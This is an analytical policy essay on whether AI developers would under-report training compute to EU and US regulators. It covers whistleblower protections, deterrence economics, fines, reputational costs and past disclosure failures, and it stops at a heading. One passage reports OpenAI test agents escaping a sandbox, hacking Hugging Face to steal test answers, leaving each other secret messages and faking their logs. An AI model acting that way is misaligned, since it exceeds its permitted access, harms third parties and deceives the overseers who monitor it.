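- California's whistleblower laws don't protect contractors, and SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators, such as METR's staff at Anthropic.
- They don't explicitly protect an employee who goes to the press.
- The state's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000 per violation.

A fired employee can also sue. Once a covered employee shows that the report contributed to the firing, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired them anyway, according to FindLaw's text of the provision. LawAI expects that the employee could win damages, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the act for not providing compensatory or punitive damages. The provision mentions legal fees and court orders but not damages, although it preserves remedies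 under other laws.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report violations internally. The company must tell its directors about these reports every quarter, except that it need not tell a director about a report that accuses them. This gives the board some chance of learning about a run that managers have hidden. But if only 20 people know both figures, managers may be able to guess who reported the problem, and LawAI notes that nothing explicitly forbids them from trying to find out.

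| Law or programme | Whom it protects | Is a false or missing compute report covered? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's special provisions | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if the company broke the act |
| California's general law | All employees, but not contractors | Yes, if the company broke a state or federal law |
| New York's general law | Current and former employees and individual contractors | Yes, if the person reasonably believes the company broke the law |
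| Illinois's general law | Employees | Yes, if the employee believes in good faith that the company broke a state or federal law |
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors, and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work | Yes |
| SEC whistleblower programme | People who report possible securities violations | Only if the false report also broke securities law, for example by misleading investors |
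| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors | Probably not, because no federal law requires compute reports |

Employees in Europe can report violations of the AI Act anonymously through an online channel that the AI Office opened in November 2025. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered such reports since 2 August 2026. It protects people who report a false compute figure to the authorities, whether or not the model is dangerous, and those who go to the press after the authorities have failed to act in time.

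However, most people who would know how much compute a leading model used work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco could report through the AI Office's channel, but probably couldn't enforce European employment protections against an American employer. California's general whistleblower law wouldn't clearly help, because it covers reports of violations of local, state and federal rules, not European ones. The engineer would have a better claim if the same conduct also broke an American law.

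Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it as of December 2026. The bill would protect people who report violations of federal law involving AI, or dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Without a federal duty to report compute, it might not protect an employee who reports that a firm gave the EU a false figure.

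### Would a reward be large enough?

Rahman recommends a reward programme, modelled on the SEC's, for people who report unauthorized training runs. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Rahman also points to the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate had passed by the time of writing. It would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export rules.

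The same formula would pay little under SB 53. A whistleblower would receive only $100,000 to $300,000 from the maximum fine of $1 million. In the cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, successful whistleblowers under the False Claims Act received an average of $46.7 million. A share of an EU fine could be much larger, but the EU doesn't pay rewards for reporting violations of the AI Act.

A senior AI engineer could own shares worth far more than $300,000. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee that employees who refused would lose "all the equity" they had in the company. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

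After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it would not take back equity that employees had already earned. SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts that stop covered employees from reporting violations to the authorities. But San Francisco Public Press points out that the act doesn't mention taking back equity. A company could also punish a whistleblower in ways that are harder to prove, such as withholding future share grants.

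Some employees speak out anyway. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

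These resignations show that senior staff will publicly criticize their employers, but neither was reported as an accusation about compute figures. General criticism is also safer than disclosing a confidential number. Someone in Robinson's position might well know what a company had told regulators, but would need the training records to prove it false. Employees normally lose access to those records when they resign.

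## What would a firm lose if it were caught?

The European Commission could fine a large AI firm hundreds of millions of dollars for reporting a false compute figure, and could make the firm withdraw the model from the European market. California, New York and Illinois could fine it only a few million dollars. At present a firm saves so little by hiding a model that even a small chance of a large EU fine should deter it. The firm would probably lose less from damage to its reputation than companies lose when they cheat customers or investors, unless the lie made those groups doubt its other claims.

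### When does breaking a rule pay?

Economists usually approach this question with a model that Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money for something else. An offender's expected utility (the average satisfaction they can expect) is:

expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

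Y is the gain from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, and p is the probability that the authorities catch and convict the offender. U converts money into satisfaction, which allows for people who dislike risk or enjoy it.

A firm that cares only about the average result in dollars can ignore U. Breaking the rule then pays if Y is greater than p × f, so the break-even probability of detection is Y ÷ f. This assumes the firm keeps its gain even if it is caught. If it also loses the gain, the break-even probability is Y ÷ (Y + f), which is slightly lower when the fine is large.

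For a firm that is neutral about risk, a 1% chance of losing $1 billion is as bad as a 10% chance of losing $100 million. Becker showed that in this model, the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity only if offenders like taking risks, though he noted that judges tend to think certainty matters more in general. If offenders are neutral about risk, a government can save money by catching very few and fining them heavily. The EU is in roughly that position, with a small enforcement staff and a high maximum fine.

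The model treats the offender as one person with one set of interests, but a company's managers may gain from a violation that costs its shareholders money, or refuse to commit one that would be profitable. No one at the company knows p, the chance of discovery, either. An executive who thinks it is zero will ignore the fine, whatever its size.

### What the law could cost

| Source of liability | Maximum | Would a false compute figure trigger it? |
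|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| EU AI Act, market restriction | Withdrawal of the model from the EU | Possibly |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Only through a missing report or another breach of the act |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | As in California |
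| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently similar to New York's | As in California |
| US federal false-statement law | Five years in prison, plus fines | Only if the firm lied to the federal government |
| US securities fraud law | 20 years in prison, plus fines and damages | Only if the firm misled investors |

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a firm can be fined for negligence as well as intent, so it could be liable for a careless undercount. Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is a separate ground for a fine, and so is refusing a request for information, as Stan points out. A developer that hid a model and then lied when the AI Office asked about it would have broken the rules twice.

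For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $900 million. For Alphabet, whose 2025 revenue was just over $400 billion, it is about $12 billion. But the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and the fine must be proportionate. A first offence that harmed nobody would probably cost much less than the maximum. The Commission must also give the company a hearing, and the Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

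Losing access to the EU market could cost a firm more than a fine. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Suppose the company with $30 billion in revenue earns a fifth of it in the EU, mostly from one model. Each month without that model would cost it up to $500 million in sales, so two months could cost more than the largest possible fine. The Commission might hesitate to withdraw a popular model that European businesses use over a paperwork violation, and it would have less reason to withdraw the model once the firm had corrected the figure and completed the tests.

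The state fines are much smaller. If a hidden model led to three violations in each state, the maximum fines would total $3 million in California and $7 million in New York, assuming New York treated the second and third violations as repeats.

Federal criminal law may add little to a firm's potential losses. The main false-statement statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, covers lies to the federal government, but no federal agency currently collects compute figures. The statute generally wouldn't cover a false notice to the EU or a failure to report to California. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors must show that the offender schemed to obtain money or property. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court overturned fraud convictions over false applications for a gambling licence because an unissued licence was not the state's property. A developer that lied only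 to escape regulation could make a similar argument.

Securities law is a greater danger. Rule 10b-5 forbids materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities, and it covers private companies that sell shares as well as listed ones. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that saying nothing at all does not break the part of the rule that covers misleading statements, so a company doesn't have to disclose every violation to its investors. But if it told them that it complied with AI law while hiding a model from the Commission, they could sue if the shares fell when the truth came out. Investors have sued over hidden violations of other laws. When the Justice Department indicted the auction house Sotheby's for price fixing, shareholders sued it for not disclosing that much of its revenue depended on the scheme.

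### A worked example: a $20 million gain

A hypothetical developer has $30 billion in revenue and a market value of $500 billion. It would gain $20 million by hiding a model, more than ten times the roughly $1.5 million it would save on reporting and testing today. The additional gain could come from skipping security work or avoiding a short delay.

A $1 million fine can't deter this firm by itself, because the firm would still keep $19 million of its $20 million gain if the authorities caught it every time. A $900 million fine deters it once the probability of detection exceeds 20 ÷ 900, or about 2.2%.

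The next table gives the break-even probability for other gains and losses. The $90 million column shows what happens if the Commission imposes only a tenth of the maximum. The $5 billion column represents a 1% fall in the company's market value.

| Gain from hiding the model | Loss of $1 million | Loss of $90 million | Loss of $900 million | Loss of $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million (present savings) | Never deters | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
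| $20 million | Never deters | 22% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| $3 billion (a banned model's profit) | Never deters | Never deters | Never deters | 60% |

The bottom row shows that a fine large enough to deter firms from breaking a reporting rule would not deter them from breaking a ban. A developer that could earn $3 billion from a prohibited model would still keep $2.1 billion after paying a $900 million fine. If the authorities caught it early enough to take away the whole profit as well, the break-even probability would be about 77%, which is still very high. A government that banned large training runs would therefore need much larger fines, prison sentences for executives, or some way to stop the training before the model earned money.

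### How often does corporate fraud come to light?

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, to estimate what share of frauds stay hidden. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, short sellers and investors examined those clients unusually closely.

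The researchers compared 353 large former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Suppose 3% of the former Andersen clients were found to have committed fraud, compared with 1% of the others. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among the former Andersen clients, then people normally discover only one fraud in three.

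The estimates ranged from 29% for securities fraud that auditors detected to 52% for cases that led to SEC enforcement. The researchers' best estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They consider this an upper limit because the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds. They also assume that Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies. This looks reasonable, since the clients showed no more signs of fraud before the scandal, and the two groups looked similar again in 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded. But the sample was small, with 21 auditor-detected frauds.

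A hidden training run is probably harder to find than accounting fraud, because nobody regularly checks a company's compute total. Investors also lose money from accounting fraud, which gives them a reason to sue, while a false compute figure may not cause anyone an obvious loss. But there are only a few large AI developers, and many people watch them closely.

The AI Office has strong powers and few people. It can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. On the day the EU's rules became enforceable, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) described Brussels as the world's top AI regulator. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit using the new powers had 36 staff, roughly one for each model that Epoch AI had counted above the EU threshold almost a year earlier. These staff must also deal with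 more urgent matters than checking compute figures, such as the escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment that July.

The office will therefore depend on tips from employees, cloud providers and rivals. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asks for stronger safeguards for third parties who give the Commission information. The draft regulation covers AI systems, meaning the products built on models, but an informant who knew about a hidden model would have the same worries about coming forward.

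Becker's p is also lower than the chance that somebody notices a violation, because the Commission must then prove it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone exposes a hidden run within two years, which is within the 1% to 31% range estimated earlier for 20 insiders. If the Commission can prove half of such cases, p is 5%. The expected cost of a $900 million fine is then $45 million, more than twice the $20 million gain in the example. The expected cost of a $90 million fine is only $4.5 million, which would deter the firm from seeking today's gain of $1.5 million but not a gain of $20 million.

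### Does reputation deter more than the fine?

Damage to a company's reputation sometimes costs it far more than legal penalties do. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 cases of false accounts that US federal authorities began to pursue between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value when the news came out, while their legal penalties averaged $23.5 million.

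Part of that fall corrected share prices that the false accounts had inflated. For a company worth $1 billion, a 38% loss is $380 million. On the study's average proportions, about $93 million of this would be the correction and $33 million would be expected legal penalties. The researchers attribute the other $253 million or so to lost reputation, meaning they expect customers, suppliers and lenders to offer the company worse terms in future. They calculated this part by subtraction, so it would also include any other cost they failed to measure.

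American cases are hard to measure because the news often comes out in stages over several years. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by studying Britain between 2001 and early 2011, when financial regulators made one announcement per case, after finishing their investigation and setting the penalty. Lawsuits by investors were also very rare. The study covered about 40 announcements, after excluding individuals, unlisted companies and cases in which the news had leaked.

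They found that reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but only when the company had wronged its own customers or investors. In those cases, its shares fell by about 2.6% over three days. When the misconduct harmed third parties, who did no business with the company, the share price did not fall significantly. This second group had only 14 cases, but it included companies that had failed to report transactions to the regulator or to guard against money laundering.

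Research on pollution also suggests that firms lose little from damage to their reputation. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* that companies lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little of the loss could be due to reputation. According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, published under the same title, the researchers examined 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured share prices over two days around the first press report. They could document fines for only 148 violations. Later researchers repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational loss.

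Customers have good reason to leave a bank that sold them a bad product, but little reason to leave a chemical company that polluted someone else's river. In a VoxEU column about the British results, the researchers concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are third parties, because the market will not punish the company for harming them.

A false compute report mostly resembles these third-party cases. The firm deceives a regulator, and the people at risk are members of the public, who might be harmed if a poorly tested model caused an accident. A business that uses the model to answer customer emails gets the same service whether the developer reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP or 2 × 10^25. It might not mind the evasion if that made the model cheaper or got it released sooner.

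There are two important exceptions. The first is a company whose customers have to trust it. Anthropic, for example, presents itself as unusually careful about safety, and its customers can't check most of what it tells them about testing, security or the use of their data. If it lied to a regulator about compute, they might reasonably wonder what else was false. Volkswagen's deception of regulators also cheated its customers, who had bought cars advertised as clean. The second is a company that made the same false claim to investors, such as in documents for a share sale.

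Armour and colleagues found that larger companies suffered proportionally smaller reputational losses, perhaps because investors already knew more about them. But even a 0.2% fall in the value of a $500 billion developer would be $1 billion, more than the maximum EU fine in the example.

### Contracts, customers and staff

A firm could also lose government work. US agencies can bar a company from federal contracts, usually for up to three years, if it has made false statements or shown a serious lack of business integrity. They can do this without a criminal conviction. Public authorities in the EU can exclude bidders for grave professional misconduct.

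Government work is still a small part of most developers' business. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A $200 million contract is well under 1% of a year's revenue for the company in the example, but ten times its $20 million gain. Agencies may be reluctant to exclude a supplier when only a few companies offer models of similar quality. They are also less likely to punish a firm for deceiving a European regulator than for deceiving them.

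Business customers could matter more. If 1% of the example company's revenue went to a rival, the company would lose $300 million in a year. Many companies already use models from several developers, so they could move work from one to another fairly easily. Banks, hospitals and other regulated customers have the most reason to leave, because their regulators may ask why they rely on a supplier that falsified its records. But if the Commission withdrew the model, European customers would have to switch even if they still trusted the developer.

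The firm might also lose employees, including senior researchers, for whom developers compete fiercely. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some of them pay packages worth more than $100 million. If 20 researchers resigned in protest and each cost $10 million to replace, the firm would lose $200 million and some of its lead over rivals. Nobody seems to have measured how AI researchers respond to a proven violation. Some, such as Kokotajlo and Coxon, have resigned over safety, but most of their colleagues stayed.

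A firm could easily suffer none of these losses, but the risk of them makes up for some of the weakness of the state laws. A developer caught hiding a model in California might pay a $1 million fine and then lose many times that amount in sales.

### When managers gain and shareholders pay

Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud costs a company 25% of its share value on average if it is discovered, and 11% even if it isn't, because covering it up is expensive. With a one-in-three chance of discovery, the average cost is about 16%. If that is right, most corporate fraud is bad for shareholders, yet the researchers estimate that 10% of large listed American companies are committing securities fraud in any given year. They explain that managers who own only a small fraction of the shares may enrich themselves by breaking the law, even when the company loses more than it gains.

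The same could happen with compute. Suppose an executive owns 0.1% of the company in the example and will receive a $5 million bonus if its model comes out before a rival's. Hiding the model from the Commission would save enough time to earn the bonus. With a 5% chance of a $900 million fine, the expected cost to shareholders is $45 million, but the executive's share of that is only $45,000. Even if being caught also meant being fired and losing $20 million in future pay, the executive's expected loss would be just over $1 million, about a fifth of the bonus.

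The EU fine does little to change this, because Article 101 applies to the provider, not its executives. The state laws' fines also fall on the developer. An executive's main risks would be dismissal, a shareholder lawsuit or, if the lie reached investors or federal officials, prosecution. Insurance often pays for lawsuits against directors and senior managers, but not after a conviction. According to Dyck and colleagues, this is why the alleged frauds in their data all ended in settlements before a final verdict.

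## How have AI firms treated the reporting duties they already have?

Large AI firms have published safety reports late, left out information and interpreted their own promises narrowly. No court or regulator appears to have found that one of them filed a false report, although in November 2026 California accused OpenAI of misleading the public. None of the main disputes concerns a compute figure. This is weak evidence that the figures are right, because only the EU requires firms to report them, and it has been able to enforce that duty for only four months.

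### Promises that nobody could enforce

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine others had joined by mid-2024. The commitments included publishing reports on significant new models and protecting the models' parameters from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting parameters was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

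A company with excellent security for its parameters would still score zero if it had published nothing about that security. The scores are therefore a fair measure of how much companies disclose when nobody can force them to, but they don't reliably show how safe the companies are.

Developers usually describe a new model's abilities, tests and risks in a document called a model card or system card. In 2025 three leading developers published one late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for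 dangerous capabilities, but outsiders couldn't see the results. xAI had also missed its own May deadline for a final safety framework.

Google and OpenAI both argued, in effect, that their promises did not cover the release in question. OpenAI had the better case, since it already offered more capable models than GPT-4.1. Google's case was weaker because Gemini 2.5 Pro was its best model and was available to the public. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, which assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year, has since warned that many of them are quietly retreating from safety commitments.

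Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The code is voluntary, so Meta broke no rule by refusing, and it must still comply with the Act. Meta also refused openly, which suggests it was not trying to hide anything.

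### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

California has turned some of these promises into duties. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and forbidden them from making misleading statements about whether they do. Developers largely decide what their frameworks contain. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for these documents.

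The first public accusation came within weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking the act when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

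OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also conceded having no definitive test for this kind of independence and relying on rough substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

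A company that clarifies a rule on the day it needs an exception looks bad, but this doesn't prove that it broke the rule.

The Midas Project's second accusation is easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, and said in it that each new model would get a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for its next three releases, ending with GPT-6 Astra in September.

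OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the act. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But that framework has no assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project. Even if OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, each model's transparency report must summarize such assessments if they concern catastrophic risk, and the act counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a possible source of that risk.

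The Midas Project can't seek the act's penalties itself. The Attorney General enforces them, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. In February, the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. No authority appears to have ruled on either accusation.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion became public

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The attack involved about 700 agents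 and lasted roughly two and a half days.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But the news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged noticing irregular activity as early as May.

OpenAI then let METR and another research nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigate. They found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. But OpenAI limited the inquiry to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked.

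The public learned of the attack because the victim noticed it and OpenAI chose to explain it, but a false compute figure has no victim to notice it.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same way. Arnold and Llerena count four kinds, three of which require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

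On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at California's emergency office, told legislators that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but less certain view in July. They thought the models had arguably deceived OpenAI, and arguably outside a test designed to provoke deception. The hardest condition to satisfy was a higher risk of catastrophe, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. They also noted that nothing public at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide their work. METR's findings about the faked logs, which came out later in August, strengthen the case that the models deceived OpenAI but do less to show a higher risk of catastrophe.

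A mandatory report would have told the state little anyway, since the laws require hardly more than the date and a short summary.

Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover any of these incidents either. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It has since asked California to broaden the act.

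### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which cover far more than AI. No court appears to have ruled on its allegations.

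Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

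If those figures are right, the public knew of about a third of the incidents. OpenAI may have counted incidents more broadly for investigators than for the public, and SB 53 probably did not require it to report most of them. But the larger number emerged only after an authority with subpoena powers began asking.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. For checking compute totals, this is the most serious accusation, because a regulator would need the same kind of cooperation to see training records. However, this is the state's side of a dispute over documents, and companies under investigation often contest how much they must hand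 over.

California could bring a similar suit over a false statement about compute. If a developer told its customers that a model was below 10^26 FLOP when it knew otherwise, the state could argue that the developer had misled the public.

### The AI Office's first questions

In August, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, thought the requests were more demanding than the title suggested. They showed that the office expected providers to have already prepared their documentation and checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk, which mostly means adding up their training compute. The office also asked providers with systemic-risk models about their stricter duties.

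Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. It is unclear how providers answered the requests, or whether the office was satisfied. The office has also opened a complaint tool and a separate channel for companies that build on other firms' models, so it does not have to rely entirely on what providers declare.

### Accusations about compute

Perhaps the best-known accusation that a developer understated its computing resources concerns DeepSeek. In its December 2024 report on V3, the Chinese company put the training cost at about $5.6 million. The next month, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, gave a similar number and said DeepSeek couldn't discuss the chips because of American export controls.

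But those estimates covered all the chips the company could use, and DeepSeek had said that its $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments. Its figures for the training run are consistent with each other. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek also reported 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training. At roughly 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, that gives the same total if utilisation was about 34%, which is normal. DeepSeek supplied both the token count and the chip-hours, so this check could not detect carefully falsified figures. DeepSeek had no legal duty to publish any of these figures.

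The lack of a proven case elsewhere would be stronger evidence of compliance if authorities were looking hard for violations. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain developer has hidden a run. If a hidden run had only a 5% chance of being discovered by now, hearing nothing should lower the observer's estimate to about 9.5%. If the chance of discovery were 80%, the estimate should fall to about 2%.

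The true chance is probably closer to the lower figure. Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 relies on companies to disclose and public bodies to verify, but that California still needs to get better at evaluating the disclosures it receives. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the act.

Outsiders can't easily find out how AI firms have treated their reporting duties. CalMatters (2025) reports that the act's transparency measures don't give the public full visibility. The statute's text on Counsel Stack requires the state to leave trade secrets out of the incident reports it publishes, and a compute total could well be a trade secret.

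### Which kind of failure is most common?

| Conduct | Kind of failure | Was the duty binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Delay, defended by a narrow reading | No |
| xAI's safety framework and Grok 4 model card | Delay | No |
| OpenAI's missing system card for GPT-4.1 | Narrow reading | No |
| OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Narrow reading (breach alleged) | Yes |
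| OpenAI's missing risk tiers | Omission (breach alleged) | Yes |
| OpenAI's undisclosed losses of control | Omission; possibly concealment, if California is right | Disputed |

Narrow reading is the most common kind, especially since OpenAI also answered the complaint about risk tiers by pointing to a different framework. Only the California suit alleges anything close to concealment. This pattern may partly reflect what outsiders can see, because a company has to state a narrow reading publicly to defend itself, while successful concealment would not appear in the table.

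A firm that read a compute reporting rule narrowly would count in the way that favoured it most. For example, it might decide that a later round of reinforcement learning was not a "material" modification under California's law.

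## How were companies that deceived regulators found out?

Employees exposed Uber's deception of city inspectors by leaking information to journalists, and independent researchers exposed Volkswagen's deception about emissions by testing its cars on the road. Leaked documents showed how Meta removed scam advertisements that regulators were likely to see, though Meta denies misleading anyone. Regulators' routine checks did not uncover any of these practices first. Volkswagen has paid more than €30 billion, Uber paid very little, and Meta's case is unresolved. A false compute report would be harder to expose than Volkswagen's emissions software, because outsiders can measure exhaust fumes far better than training compute.

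### Uber hid its cars from inspectors

In its early years, the ride-hailing company Uber often opened in cities that had not given it permission. Inspectors could catch its drivers by ordering a ride and waiting for the car. From 2014, Uber used a software tool called Greyball to identify accounts that probably belonged to officials, show them cars that did not exist, and cancel their rides.

Four current and former Uber employees described Greyball to The New York Times, which broke the story on 3 March 2017. The newspaper reported that at least 50 people at Uber knew about the tool and that some of them doubted it was legal or ethical. Uber's general counsel had approved it, according to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017). Greyball was part of a wider programme for excluding people who Uber thought were misusing its service, including people who might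 attack its drivers.

Portland, Oregon, had seen the effects much earlier. On 5 December 2014 a city official ordered four Uber cars within half an hour, and all four drivers cancelled. The city described this in a court filing that month, when it sued to stop Uber operating without permits. But drivers can cancel for innocent reasons, and the city seems not to have learned the real reason until the newspaper published it more than two years later.

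Portland then asked Uber for its records. Uber's first reply was incomplete, so the city asked again. Uber then admitted that it had tagged 17 accounts and blocked 29 ride requests over two weeks. The city linked 16 of those accounts to government officials.

To check whether Uber had continued using Greyball, the city compared two kinds of inspection. Its officers ordered some cars through the app and walked up to others in an airport waiting area, where Uber couldn't use Greyball to choose which cars they inspected. If Uber had been sending its best drivers to officers it recognized, the cars ordered through the app should have done better, but the results were similar. The bureau found no sign of evasion after April 2015, but warned that it is "inherently difficult to prove a negative".

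Five days after the story appeared, Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, said the company would stop using Greyball against officials, according to Fortune (2017). Portland closed its investigation that September. The city decided not to penalize the company, according to Engadget's *Portland finds Uber used 'Greyball' to evade 16 authorities* (2017). Federal prosecutors in California also investigated, but they don't appear to have charged anyone over Greyball. (A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of hiding a data breach from the Federal Trade Commission, which was a separate matter.)

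The most serious threat to Uber's business came from London, where it had about 40,000 drivers. In September 2017 the city's transport authority refused to renew its licence. One of the four reasons was how Uber had explained its use of Greyball. The others concerned its reporting of serious crimes and its checks on drivers. Uber kept operating while it appealed, and in June 2018 a court granted it a 15-month licence after the company had changed its management and practices. It is impossible to say how much Greyball contributed to these decisions.

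### Volkswagen's cars passed only in the laboratory

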